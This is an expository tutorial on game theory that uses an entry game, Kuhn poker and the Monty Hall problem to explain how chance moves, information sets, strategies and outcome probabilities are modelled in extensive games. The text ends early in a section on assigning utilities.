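# Solving sequential games with chance moves: expected utility, the normal form, and pure Nash and subgame perfect equilibria

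## Games in which chance also moves

A sequential game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several decision-makers act one after another and the result for each depends on what the others do. Examples include chess, poker, a wage negotiation, and a contest between two firms over a market. Game theory, the field that studies such models, calls the decision-makers players, whether they are people or companies. In many of these games, the players do not control everything that happens. Poker players do not choose the cards they are dealt, and a firm that opens a shop cannot choose how many customers will want its goods. Game theorists model such events as chance moves, or "moves by nature", which are points in the game where a random draw with stated probabilities determines the next action.

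Solving a game means working out how it might go if every player understands it and pursues their own ends. One kind of solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing plan alone. Another is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every later part of it. Chance moves don't change these definitions, but they do change how the equilibria are found, because the players' plans no longer lead to one certain ending and each player has to compare gambles.

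### The entry game

Two firms and one random draw are enough to show every step. An incumbent has a market to itself, and an entrant is thinking of coming in. The entrant moves first and chooses Out or In. Out ends the game at once. After In, chance draws the state of demand, High or Low, with probability 1/2 each, and both firms see the draw. The incumbent then chooses Share, which means living with the newcomer, or Fight, which might mean a price war. That ends the game. The payoffs, numbers that measure how much each firm values each ending, are these:

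| Ending | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 8 |
| In, High, Share | 6 | 5 |
| In, High, Fight | −2 | 3 |
| In, Low, Share | 2 | 1 |
| In, Low, Fight | −2 | 2 |

The incumbent gets its highest payoff, 8, when the entrant stays out. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent's better choice depends on demand. With High demand it gets 5 from sharing and 3 from fighting, while with Low demand it gets 1 from sharing and 2 from fighting. The entrant does better than its Out payoff of 1 whenever the incumbent shares, and loses 2 in any fight. It has to decide before anyone knows the demand.

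In their graduate textbook *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) analyse a similar game, in which a chain-store has a branch in each of several cities and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitor chooses In or Out, and the chain-store responds to entry by fighting or cooperating. That game has no chance moves, and after any entry the chain-store gets 2 in that city if it cooperates and 0 if it fights. In the entry game, demand is random, so the incumbent has two different situations to plan for.

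### Histories, trees and information

Osborne and Rubinstein build the formal model from histories, which are sequences of actions, by players or by chance, from the start of the game. The entry game has nine histories: the empty history, before anyone has acted; Out; In; (In, High); (In, Low); and the four sequences that add Share or Fight to the last two. Five of the nine are terminal, meaning that the game is over after them, and these are the five rows of the table. The model specifies who acts after each of the other four: the entrant after the empty history, chance after In, and the incumbent after (In, High) and (In, Low).

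There is no need to list the available actions separately. If H is the set of all histories, then the actions open after a history h are

A(h) = {a : (h, a) is in H},

that is, every action that extends h to another history. After In, for example, H contains (In, High) and (In, Low), so A(In) = {High, Low}. H has to satisfy a consistency condition: whenever a sequence belongs to H, so does every shorter sequence that begins it. Otherwise the model would contain points in the game with no way of getting to them.

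The extensive form of the game, or simply the extensive game, consists of the players, the histories, the rule about who moves, the probabilities at the chance moves and the players' preferences. It can be drawn as a game tree, with a point for each history, a line for each action, and the payoffs at the tips. Many texts take the tree as the basic object, while Osborne and Rubinstein find it more natural to start from the actions. For finite games like this one the choice is a matter of taste, since each point of the tree corresponds to exactly one history.

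The entry game has perfect information, meaning that every player who moves knows all earlier actions, including those of chance. Poker does not, because players bet without seeing the others' cards. To describe such games, the model groups points of the tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart into an information set. Osborne (2005) explains in *Strategic and extensive games* that the same actions must be available at every point of an information set, because otherwise the player could work out the true history from the available actions.

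The incumbent sees the demand before it responds, so (In, High) and (In, Low) are separate information sets, and it can share in one case and fight in the other. If it had to respond before seeing the demand, the two histories would form one information set, and it would have to choose the same action in both cases.

### Strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan that gives one action at every information set of a player. The entrant has one information set and so two pure strategies, Out and In. The incumbent has two information sets with two actions at each, and therefore four plans:

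- SS: Share if demand is High, Share if it is Low
- SF: Share if High, Fight if Low
- FS: Fight if High, Share if Low
- FF: Fight in both cases

The first letter refers to High and the second to Low. The number of plans is the product of the numbers of actions at each information set, so it grows quickly. With ten possible levels of demand instead of two, the incumbent would have 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, plans.

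A strategy has to cover points that play may never reach. If the incumbent adopts SF and demand turns out High, the F is never used, and if the entrant stays out, neither letter is. The incumbent's plan still matters, because the entrant cannot judge Out without it. Staying out gives the entrant 1. Entering against FF gives a certain −2, so Out is better, but entering against SS gives 6 or 2, so Out is worse.

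The requirement looks stranger when a player's own earlier action rules out the later point. In an example from Osborne, player 1 can choose X, which ends the game with payoffs (2, 0), or W. After W, player 2 can choose y, which ends the game with payoffs (3, 1), or x. After x, player 1 chooses Y, for (1, 2), or Z, for (0, 0). Under the definition, player 1 has four strategies, WY, WZ, XY and XZ. The last two are different strategies even though a player who begins with X never gets to choose between Y and Z. The difference matters because player 2's choice depends on what player 2 expects player 1 to do after x. If player 2 expects Y, player 2 chooses x, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. W then gives player 1 only 1, so X is the better choice. If player 2 expects Z, player 2 chooses y, and W is better for player 1 because it gives 3.

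Osborne and Rubinstein concede that such a strategy is more than an ordinary plan of action, since nobody plans for situations that the plan itself excludes. They suggest reading the extra part as the other players' belief about what the player would do after departing from the plan. But a player does not choose what others believe, so it becomes awkward to speak of "choosing" a strategy, and in games with three or more players this reading requires all the others to hold the same belief. Osborne also offers another reading, in which players occasionally make mistakes and the strategy covers what they do afterwards, but admits that it is strained for points in the game that players could reach only through a long series of mistakes. The puzzle does not arise in the entry game, because neither firm moves twice.

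Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among their pure strategies, such as a coin toss by the incumbent between SS and SF. The standard reason for mixing is concealment. The economist Reinhard Selten (2001), in *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt* ("The conceptual foundations of game theory then and now"), illustrates it with a game in which one player hides a match in the left or right hand and the other guesses where it is, for a stake of one euro. A hider who favours the left hand loses on average to a guesser who knows it. A hider who chooses each hand with probability 1/2 breaks even on average whatever the guesser does. Players have much less to hide in games with perfect information, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that mixed strategies add little there. The player sets the probabilities in a mixed strategy, whereas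 the rules of the game set those of a chance move, such as the 1/2 for High demand.

### From a pair of plans to an equilibrium

In a game without chance moves, one plan for each player determines a single ending, which can be found by starting at the top of the tree and following the planned action at each move. In the entry game, suppose the entrant's plan is In and the incumbent's is SF. Chance moves after In. With probability 1/2 demand is High and play ends at (In, High, Share), and with probability 1/2 it is Low and play ends at (In, Low, Fight). The result is a lottery over two endings, even though neither firm randomizes. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore define the outcome of a set of strategies in a game with chance moves as a probability distribution over terminal histories, and they require each player to have preferences over such lotteries. A ranking of single endings would not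 be enough, because knowing that the entrant prefers 6 to 1 and 1 to −2 does not settle whether it prefers an even chance of 6 or −2 to a sure 1.

To find the equilibria, one first draws the game tree with a probability on every chance branch and lists each player's pure strategies. Each strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each player, determines the probability of each ending, called the outcome distribution. A player's expected utility from the profile is the average of that player's utilities over the endings, weighted by these probabilities. The table of expected utilities for all profiles is the normal form, also called the strategic form. For the entry game it has two rows for the entrant and four columns for the incumbent. A cell is a pure Nash equilibrium if the entrant cannot do better in the other row of the same column and the incumbent cannot do better in another column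 of the same row. Finding subgame perfect equilibria requires the tree, because the table does not record the order of the moves. Backward induction solves the last decisions first and works towards the start, averaging utilities wherever chance moves.

### Where the model came from

In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), John von Neumann (1928) proved game theory's first major theorem, that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. Hardly anyone noticed at the time, according to András Simonovits (2024) in *John von Neumann's game-theoretic legacy*. Attention came in 1944, when von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Selten credits the book with the extensive form, the idea of a strategy, the normal form, and a theory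 of utility that made it meaningful to average payoffs.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern moved quickly from the game tree to the normal form, which in Selten's account contained everything that mattered for their purposes. They described what amounts to backward induction but rejected it, even for games in which it gives a single answer, because the second-to-last mover could pay the last mover to act differently. In the entry game, for example, suppose that the payoffs are sums of money and that the entrant is in with Low demand. The incumbent prefers Fight, which gives it 2 and the entrant −2. If the entrant paid the incumbent 2 to choose Share, the incumbent would end with 3 and the entrant with 0, which is better for both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players strike every profitable bargain of this kind outside the rules of the game. Selten notes that theorists now often write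 the offers into the rules as moves and use the analysis to determine whether the players cooperate. The entry game has no such move, so the entrant cannot make this offer.

The modern game tree owes much to the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who set out a formulation in 1950 and developed it in *Extensive games and the problem of information* (1953). Osborne credits the notion of an extensive game to the 1944 book and Kuhn's two papers, and the version in terms of histories to Rubinstein. Meanwhile, John Nash had defined equilibrium for any finite number of players, without requiring that one side's gain be the other's loss. Nash equilibria turned out to be plentiful, and some rest on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. In 1965 Selten, studying a market with a few sellers and sluggish demand, introduced subgame perfection, which removes such equilibria by requiring equilibrium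 in the parts of a game as well as in the whole. Selten later commented that working directly from the extensive form had proved better for ideas like this.

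## Writing down the chance moves

### The definition

To bring chance into the formal model, Osborne and Rubinstein let the rule about who moves assign some histories to chance and attach probabilities to the actions that follow them. An extensive game with perfect information and chance moves has five parts:

- a finite set N of players
- a set H of histories
- a function P that assigns to each nonterminal history either a player or c, which stands for chance
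- for each history h with P(h) = c, a probability measure f_c(·|h) on the available actions A(h), independent of every other such measure, where f_c(a|h) is the probability that action a occurs after h
- for each player, a preference relation on lotteries over the terminal histories

In the entry game, chance moves only after In, so we need only one probability measure, with f_c(High|In) = f_c(Low|In) = 1/2. Since c is not a member of N, chance has no preferences and no strategy. The players' strategies are defined as before.

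For games with hidden information, Osborne and Rubinstein add the players' information sets as a sixth part and require that each player's preferences can be represented by the expected value of a payoff function.

The definition leaves the modeller to decide what counts as chance, which probabilities to use, who sees the result, and where to put the chance move in the tree.

### Chance or another player

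An uncertain event belongs to chance if its probabilities would stay the same whatever the players planned to do. Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, calls Nature a pseudo-player whose actions are "purely mechanical and probabilistic", and Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, describes a chance node as controlled by an entity with no strategic interest in the outcome. This matters because finding an equilibrium involves checking what would happen if one player changed plan while the chance probabilities stayed fixed.

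Strass's example is the Monty Hall problem. A guest on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host opens a different door with a goat behind it, and the guest may stay or switch. Strass calls the host "the other player" but assigns the host's move to Nature in the tree. That works because the rules nearly determine the host's move. If the guest has picked a goat, the host can open only one door, which gets probability 1. If the guest has picked the car, the host can open either of the other two, and each gets probability 1/2. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3.

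Suppose instead that the host wants to keep the car and may choose whether to open a door. The host could then open one only when the guest's first pick was right, and every guest who switched would lose. The host's behaviour now depends on what the host expects the guest to do, so we can't model it with fixed probabilities and must give the host payoffs and strategies. The same question comes up in the entry game if demand is Low whenever some third firm launches a substitute. A chance move can reasonably represent that decision if the firm ignores the other two, but a firm that launches in response to entry is a third player.

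### Probabilities that depend on the history

In the notation f_c(a|h), every probability is conditional on what has already happened. Kuhn poker, a small card game, shows why this matters. In the version in Farina's *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024), the dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives one card to each of two players. Farina writes the deal as a single chance move with six actions, one for each ordered pair of cards, each with probability 1/6.

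The deal can also be written as two chance moves. The first gives player 1 one of the three cards, with probability 1/3 each, and the second gives player 2 one of the remaining two, with probability 1/2 each. Every deal again has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probabilities on the later branches are conditional on player 1's card, so it is an easy mistake to write 1/3 there. For example, player 2 has a 1/3 chance of getting the Queen before the deal, but a 1/2 chance once player 1 holds the Jack.

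The two cards here can be drawn in one chance move or two, because no player acts between them. If a round of betting came between the draws, as in some poker games, they would have to be separate moves. The probabilities of a chance move can also depend on what players have done. For example, if the entrant could open either a large shop or a small one, the modeller could give High demand a higher probability after the large one.

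### Who sees the result

Strass points out that a game can have either chance or hidden information without the other. Etessami's *Games in Extensive Form* lists backgammon, which uses dice, as a game of perfect information because both players see every roll.

Slantchev uses Matching Pennies to show that the number of strategies each player has depends on who sees the chance move. Two players each put down a coin. Player 1 pays player 2 a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if they don't. In Slantchev's version, the players first roll a die, and if it shows 1 or 2, player 1 pays two dollars for a match instead of one. If only player 1 sees the die, player 1 has two information sets and four strategies, while player 2 has one information set and two strategies. If only player 2 sees it, these numbers are reversed. If neither sees it, each has two strategies.

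In Kuhn poker, a player sees only their own card. Player 1 with the Queen cannot tell whether player 2 has the Jack or the King, so these two deals lie in one information set, and player 1's opening decision has three information sets of two histories each. Farina then varies the rules:

- If the dealer tells player 1 what the other card is, player 1's opening decision has six information sets, each with a single history.
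- If player 1 may look at the card only after deciding to check, meaning not to bet, all six deals lie in one information set at the opening.
- If player 2 never sees her own card, all six deals lie in one information set when she responds to a check.

An information set depends on what the rules let a player see, not on what the player might infer. If player 1 bet only with a King, player 2 could infer from a bet that player 1 had one. But that inference depends on player 1's strategy, which might change, so player 2's information set still contains every deal consistent with player 2's own card. Osborne and Rubinstein accordingly treat information sets as part of the description of the game and players' inferences as part of its analysis.

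A chance move can also represent a player's uncertainty about what another player can see. In an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games*, player 1 can end the game or choose between two other actions, T and B, and believes there is a 1/3 chance that player 2 can tell T from B. A chance move that player 1 does not observe determines whether player 2 can tell them apart. Player 2 then has three information sets: one after seeing T, one after seeing B, and one for when player 2 cannot tell which was played.

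### When the draw happens

The order of moves in a tree need not match the order of events in time. Slantchev notes that the timing of a move makes no difference if nobody can observe the move. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a general principle, the interchange of moves, under which a player who knows nothing about another's action could just as well move first.

The same reasoning applies to chance. In the entry game, chance could draw demand at the start, with the entrant choosing between Out and In without seeing it. The tree grows from nine histories to eleven, because Out now appears once after High and once after Low, with payoffs of 1 and 8 both times. The entrant's two decision points form one information set, so it still has two strategies, and the incumbent still has four. Each pair of strategies leads to the same payoffs with the same probabilities as before, but the game formally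 no longer has perfect information. If the entrant saw the draw before choosing, the game would be strategically different, because the entrant could then enter only when demand was High.

A draw must come after any action that changes its probabilities, such as the choice of a large or small shop, and before any player acts on news about it. Suppose the entrant commissions a market survey and comes in only if the result is good. A tree that leaves out the survey and keeps probability 1/2 for High demand after In is wrong, because demand after In will be High more than half the time. No other fixed probability would be right either, because the correct one depends on how the entrant uses the survey. The tree needs a chance move for the survey result before the entrant's choice.

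### Private information as a first move by chance

In poker, chance deals the players their private information. Firms also have private information, such as their own costs, but it isn't dealt to them. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, proposed modelling such cases as if a chance move had dealt the information.

Harsanyi distinguished imperfect information, where players don't know all the earlier moves in the game, from incomplete information, where they don't know all its rules, including the other players' payoffs. Theorists had studied imperfect information extensively, but incomplete information seemed to lead to an endless regress. If two firms don't know each other's payoffs, firm 1's choice depends on what it expects firm 2's payoffs to be, on what it expects firm 2 to expect about firm 1's payoffs, and so on.

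Harsanyi modeled games in which players don't know their rivals' payoffs by adding a lottery at the start. Chance draws a type for each player, which sums up everything the player privately knows, and shows each player only their own type. All players know the joint probabilities of the types. Uncertainty about a rival's payoffs becomes uncertainty about an earlier chance move, so the game has complete but imperfect information.

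Harsanyi models two firms competing on price with four chance moves. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, one for each firm, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two results that concern it. The chance moves need not have taken place, and Harsanyi also offers a reading in which the players are drawn at random from large populations of different types.

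The device also covers uncertainty about which strategies a rival has. The modeller can include a strategy the rival may not have and, for the types that lack it, set its payoff so low that they would never use it.

Suppose that each firm's costs are either low or high, and that chance draws the pair with these probabilities:

| | Firm 2 low cost | Firm 2 high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low cost | 0.4 | 0.1 |
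| Firm 1 high cost | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, it knows that chance picked one of the two entries in the top row, so it believes that firm 2 also has low costs with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If firm 1 has high costs, it puts that probability at only 0.2. Firm 2 can make the same calculations, so it knows what each type of firm 1 believes, which stops the regress.

The new game is equivalent to the original only if each type's beliefs equal the conditional probabilities from a single joint distribution. According to Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, such a distribution is essentially unique if it exists, but it may not exist, for example when players have different probability estimates. In Osborne and Rubinstein's account, Harsanyi defended the common distribution by arguing that differences in players' knowledge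 should come from an objective mechanism that hands out information, not from different starting beliefs.

It is not obvious that types can always capture what players believe about each other's beliefs, because each player's possible beliefs must include beliefs about everyone else's. Osborne and Rubinstein report that Mertens and Zamir proved in 1985 that suitable sets of beliefs exist when payoffs depend on an unknown parameter.

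The rearranged entry game, in which chance draws demand first and the entrant does not see it, has Harsanyi's form. The incumbent has two types, one that knows demand is High and one that knows it is Low. The same tree therefore applies whether the incumbent learns demand after entry or knows it from the start.

### Independence

The definition requires the measure at each chance move to be independent of all the others. It still covers the two firms above, whose costs tend to go together, because the probabilities for firm 2's costs can differ depending on which branch chance took for firm 1. Chance first draws firm 1's costs, low or high with probability 1/2 each. It then gives firm 2 low costs with probability 0.8 if firm 1's costs are low and 0.2 if they are high. Both firms therefore have low costs with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as in the table, and the other three entries follow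 in the same way.

The method is general. By the definition of conditional probability, for any two events X and Y where X has positive probability,

P(X and Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

so a modeller can always write related events as successive draws, with probabilities for the later one that depend on the result of the earlier one. It does not matter which comes first, as long as nobody acts in between.

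Draws on different branches never occur in the same play of the game, so treating them as independent does not affect the analysis. Suppose the entrant could choose between two towns where demand depends on the same weather. Only the chosen town's demand affects the ending, so it makes no difference whether demand in the other town would have been the same. If the entrant could try the other town later, or see a forecast first, the shared weather would matter, and the later draw would need probabilities conditional on what had come before.

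### Checking the tree

Etessami's definition requires the probabilities at each chance node to be nonnegative and add up to 1. In the two-step deal, for example, giving each of player 2's two possible cards probability 1/3 would make a total of only 2/3. Probabilities can also add up to 1 and still be wrong. If someone put 1/2 on all of firm 2's branches in the cost example, every total would be 1, but a low-cost firm 1 would believe that firm 2 had low costs with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. To find this mistake, the modeller has to multiply out the probability of each pair of costs and compare the results with the intended table.

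Etessami's definition allows a branch with probability zero, so the modeller has to decide whether to keep it. If Low demand had probability zero in the entry game, the incumbent would have four strategies with the branch and two, Share and Fight, without it. Keeping the branch lets the modeller vary the probability later, but every incumbent strategy must then include a plan for Low demand, which can matter for some kinds of equilibrium.

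Finally, the same player must move at every point of an information set, with the same actions available. Slantchev shows how to repair a tree that fails this test, using a card game in which player 1 privately sees whether a card is red or black and may then raise the stakes, after which player 2 responds without seeing the card. Suppose player 2 can also "punt", but only if the card is black. Slantchev replaces this option with "try to punt", which is available for both colors but succeeds only if the card is black.

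## From a strategy profile to probabilities over endings

Once every chance branch has a probability, we can work out how likely each ending is under any strategy profile. We multiply the probabilities along the terminal history that leads to that ending.

### The product rule

Let s be a strategy profile and z a terminal history. Etessami gives the probability of z under s, written p_s(z), in two cases:

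- If some player's action along z differs from the one in that player's strategy, then p_s(z) = 0.
- Otherwise, p_s(z) is the product of the probabilities of the chance actions along z.

If no chance move lies along z, the product has no factors and is defined as 1. In a game without chance moves, the rule therefore gives probability 1 to one ending and 0 to the rest.

For the profile (In, SF) in the entry game, where the incumbent shares only if demand is High, the rule gives:

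| Ending | Does it fit the strategies? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Out | No, the entrant plays In | 0 |
| In, High, Share | Yes | 1/2 |
| In, High, Fight | No, the incumbent shares after High | 0 |
| In, Low, Share | No, the incumbent fights after Low | 0 |
| In, Low, Fight | Yes | 1/2 |

The other three profiles with In also give probability 1/2 to one ending with High demand and 1/2 to one with Low, but the pair of endings is different for each profile. If the entrant stays out, the ending Out has probability 1 whatever the incumbent's strategy. So the game's eight profiles produce only five different distributions.

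### Why the probabilities add up to one

In a finite game, the probabilities of the endings always add up to 1, even though the rule computes each one separately. We can prove this by induction on the length of the longest history.

Each action a after a history h has a weight w(a|h). The weight of a chance action is its probability f_c(a|h). The weight of a player's action is 1 if the player's strategy selects it and 0 if not. Then p_s(z) is the product of the weights along z. The weights of the actions available after any nonterminal history add up to 1, because chance probabilities do so by definition and a player's strategy selects exactly one action.

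If the longest history has no actions, the game is over before it starts. The empty history is the only ending, and its probability is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for every tree whose longest history has at most n actions, and take a tree whose longest history has n + 1. Each ending consists of a first action a, followed by an ending z′ of the smaller tree that starts after a. Writing p_a(z′) for the product of the weights after a, we get

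Σ_z p_s(z) = Σ_a w(a|∅) · Σ_z′ p_a(z′) = Σ_a w(a|∅) · 1 = 1.

The inner sum equals 1 because the smaller tree has at most n actions in its longest history. The smaller tree doesn't have to be a game by itself. The proof uses only the weights, so it holds even if information sets connect the smaller tree to other parts of the game.

The same argument works from any later point in the tree. The probabilities of all endings that pass through a history h add up to the probability of reaching h, which is the product of the weights leading to it. We can use this to check partial results. Under (In, SF), for example, the probabilities of the endings after (In, High) must add up to 1/2. Infinite trees require more advanced probability theory.

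### Drawing all the chance moves at once

A single chance move can also produce the same distribution. Bohnenblust (1950), in *The Theory of Games*, imagines that each player has a book listing all their strategies, one to a page. The players give their chosen page numbers to an umpire, who plays the game for them, spinning a roulette wheel or shuffling a deck at each chance move. Bohnenblust points out that, by probability theory, one chance move can replace a succession of them "without changing the game".

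To see why, define a plan for chance as a list that gives one action at every chance move in the tree, including those that play may never reach. It looks just like a player's pure strategy. The probability of a plan t is the product of the probabilities of all its actions,

q(t) = Π_h f_c(t(h)|h),

taken over every history h at which chance moves. The umpire draws one plan at the start and then has no more need of the wheel. The players' strategies and the plan together lead to one ending, and the probability of an ending is the total probability of the plans that lead to it.

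The entry game has a single chance move, so its only plans are High and Low. For a larger example, suppose that the entrant can open a large shop or a small one, and that demand is High with probability 0.6 after Large and 0.4 after Small. Chance now has four plans:

| Demand after Large | Demand after Small | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| High | Low | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
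| Low | High | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Low | Low | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

If the entrant opens a large shop, the first two plans lead to High demand, so the probability of High demand is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.6, the same as the product rule gives.

The general proof follows the same pattern. If the players' strategies don't fit z, no plan for chance can lead to it, and both methods give 0. If they do fit, the plans that lead to z are those that contain the chance actions along z, with any actions at all elsewhere. Adding up their probabilities gives

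Π_(h on z) f_c(a_h|h) × Π_(h not on z) Σ_a f_c(a|h),

where a_h is the action that follows h in z. The first product is p_s(z). Every sum in the second is 1, because it covers all the actions at one chance move, so the whole expression equals p_s(z).

The chance moves that z does not pass through therefore do not affect the probability of z, so treating draws on different branches as independent does no harm. If the same weather affected both shops, the four plans might instead have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, but demand would still be High with probability 0.6 after Large (0.4 + 0.2) and 0.4 after Small (0.4 + 0).

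This applies to one profile at a time. If the entrant opens a large shop, the probability of High demand after Small doesn't affect the outcome, but the entrant needs to know that probability to decide which shop to open.

Multiplying probabilities along the path is usually less work. A tree with twenty chance moves of two actions each has more than a million plans for chance, though a given strategy profile may reach only a few of the moves. Drawing a single plan for chance is more useful in proofs because it puts all the randomness at the start.

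### Players who randomise

If players use mixed strategies, their probabilities enter the product too. Osborne and Rubinstein define π_i(z) as the total probability of player i's pure strategies that fit z. If the players randomise independently of one another, the probability of z is

π_c(z) · π_1(z) · … · π_n(z),

where π_c(z) is the product of the chance probabilities along z.

For instance, suppose the entrant plays In with probability 3/4 and the incumbent tosses a coin between SS and SF. Both of the incumbent's strategies share after High, but only SS shares after Low. The probabilities are:

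- Out: 1/4
- In, High, Share: 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 3/8
- In, High, Fight: 0
- In, Low, Share: 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16
- In, Low, Fight: 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16

A player can also randomise separately at each information set, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy. The probability of an ending is then the product of the probabilities of the actions on the path to it, by players and by chance. An incumbent who always shares after High and tosses a coin after Low produces the same five probabilities.

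Different mixed strategies can lead to the same probabilities over endings. An incumbent who tosses one coin to choose between SS and FF takes the same action after High as after Low, while one who tosses a new coin after seeing demand may follow any of the four plans. But play reaches only one of the two information sets, so each ending is equally likely under either method. Strass gives a similar example and calls such strategies realisation-equivalent. Kuhn proved that every mixed strategy in a finite game has an equivalent behavioural strategy if the player never forgets earlier information or actions, a condition called perfect recall.

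Osborne and Rubinstein show that a forgetful player can't always replace a random choice between plans with independent random choices at each move. A single player chooses L or R, forgets which, and chooses L or R again. If the player tosses a coin between the plans "L both times" and "R both times", the endings LL and RR have probability 1/2 each. Independent choices can't produce these probabilities. To avoid LR, the player must either never choose L first or always choose L second. The first rules out LL, and the second rules out RR. Chance doesn't have this problem, because its probabilities can depend on the history.

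### The Monty Hall problem

The game show from the previous section is a good test of the product rule, because many people's intuition gives the wrong answer. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, traces the problem to two letters that the biostatistician Steve Selvin published in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant wrote in a magazine column that the guest should switch doors. She received thousands of letters, and many professional mathematicians insisted that her answer was wrong (Rosenthal 2005, *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*).

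Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the guest picks door 1. The table compares two hosts. The first always opens a door with a goat, choosing evenly between doors 2 and 3 if both have goats. The second opens door 2 or door 3 at random, regardless of where the car is.

| Car behind | Host opens | Always shows a goat | Opens at random | What wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/6 | Staying |
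| 1 | 3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/6 | Staying |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | Neither |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/6 | Switching |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/6 | Switching |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1/6 | Neither |

With the host who always shows a goat, switching wins with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and staying wins with probability 1/3. With the random host, staying and switching each win with probability 1/3, and the host reveals the car in the remaining third of cases. If the random host reveals a goat, the guest can rule out the two rows marked "Neither". The other four are equally likely, so staying and switching each win with probability 1/2.

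Rosenthal describes the second case as a host who slips on a banana peel and knocks open a door that happens to hide a goat. This case shows what is wrong with the popular argument that the first pick is right with probability 1/3, and that this can't change because the guest already knew the host would show a goat. The argument gives the correct probability of winning by switching for the usual host, but for the slipping host it gives 2/3 instead of 1/2.

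*Prize insights in probability, and one goat of a recycled error* (2010) states that the argument works only if the host is as likely to reveal a goat when the first pick is right as when it is wrong. The usual host reveals a goat with probability 1 in both cases. The random host does so with probability 1 if the pick is right but only 1/2 if it is wrong, so seeing a goat is evidence that the pick was right. The same article finds that Jason Rosenhouse's book on the Monty Hall problem and an earlier book by Havil both made this mistake.

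Even a host who always shows a goat may favour one door. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The first two rows of the table then have probabilities (1 − q)/3 and q/3, which still add up to 1/3, so switching wins 2/3 of the time whatever q is. But a guest who sees door 3 open should put the chance that switching wins at

(1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q).

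In Rosenthal's example, a tired host opens the lowest-numbered door available, so q = 0. If this host opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2. If the host opens door 2, switching and staying are equally likely to win. For any q, the chance of winning by switching after the host opens door 3 is 1/(1 + q), which is never below 1/2. The chance after door 2 is never below 1/2 either, so Gill concludes that no strategy beats always switching when the car is equally likely to be behind each door.

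The guest doesn't need that assumption if they choose the first door at random. Wherever the car is, the first pick is then right with probability 1/3, and switching wins with probability 2/3. Gill considers this guarantee the best reason to switch, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how the show hides the car or how the host chooses a door. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) draws the tree with a random first pick and the car fixed behind door A. One of its endings has probability 1.0 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.165, which matches the 1/6 in the table up to rounding.

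### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities. When the guest picks door 1 and the car is behind door 2, the usual host has to open door 3, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The mistake is to replace the 1 with 1/2, the overall probability that the host opens door 3 after the guest picks door 1 (1/6 + 1/3). Making this mistake in every row gives the random host's column, which still adds up to 1 but assigns probability 1/6 to each of two endings that can't happen.

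The market survey from the previous section can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the survey is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and demand is High with probability 0.8 after a good survey and 0.2 after a bad one, so demand is High with probability 1/2 overall. If the entrant comes in only after a good survey and the incumbent plays SF, the correct probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for a shared market, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a fight, and 0.5 for staying out. Using the overall 1/2 for demand, instead of the 0.8 that applies after a good survey, gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. These also add up to 1, but the probability of a fight is two and a half times the correct value.

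Another mistake is to count endings as if they were equally likely. With the usual host, four endings are possible after the guest picks door 1, and staying wins in two of them. Those two have probability 1/6 each and the other two have 1/3 each, so staying wins with probability 1/3, not 1/2.

People also sometimes assign probabilities to an action that the strategy already specifies. They might put 1/2 each on sharing and fighting because the incumbent could do either. If the entrant plays In, this gives each of the four endings after entry probability 1/4. But under SF the incumbent never fights when demand is High, so that ending has probability 0. The 1/4 probabilities would be right for an incumbent who tosses a coin in both states of demand.

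## Giving the endings utilities

An outcome distribution gives the probability of each ending. To choose a strategy, a player has to compare these distributions, for example the certainty of Out with an even chance of sharing a strong market or fighting over a weak one. Game theorists compare them by giving each ending a number, called its utility, and averaging the utilities, weighted by probability.

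### When a ranking is enough

In a game without chance moves, each profile of pure strategies leads to one ending. A player who considers changing strategy therefore only needs to know which of two endings is better, not by how much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to inform on the other, and Osborne gives the four outcomes the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The payoffs 300, 2, 1 and −50 would lead to the same pure equilibria because they put the outcomes in the same order.

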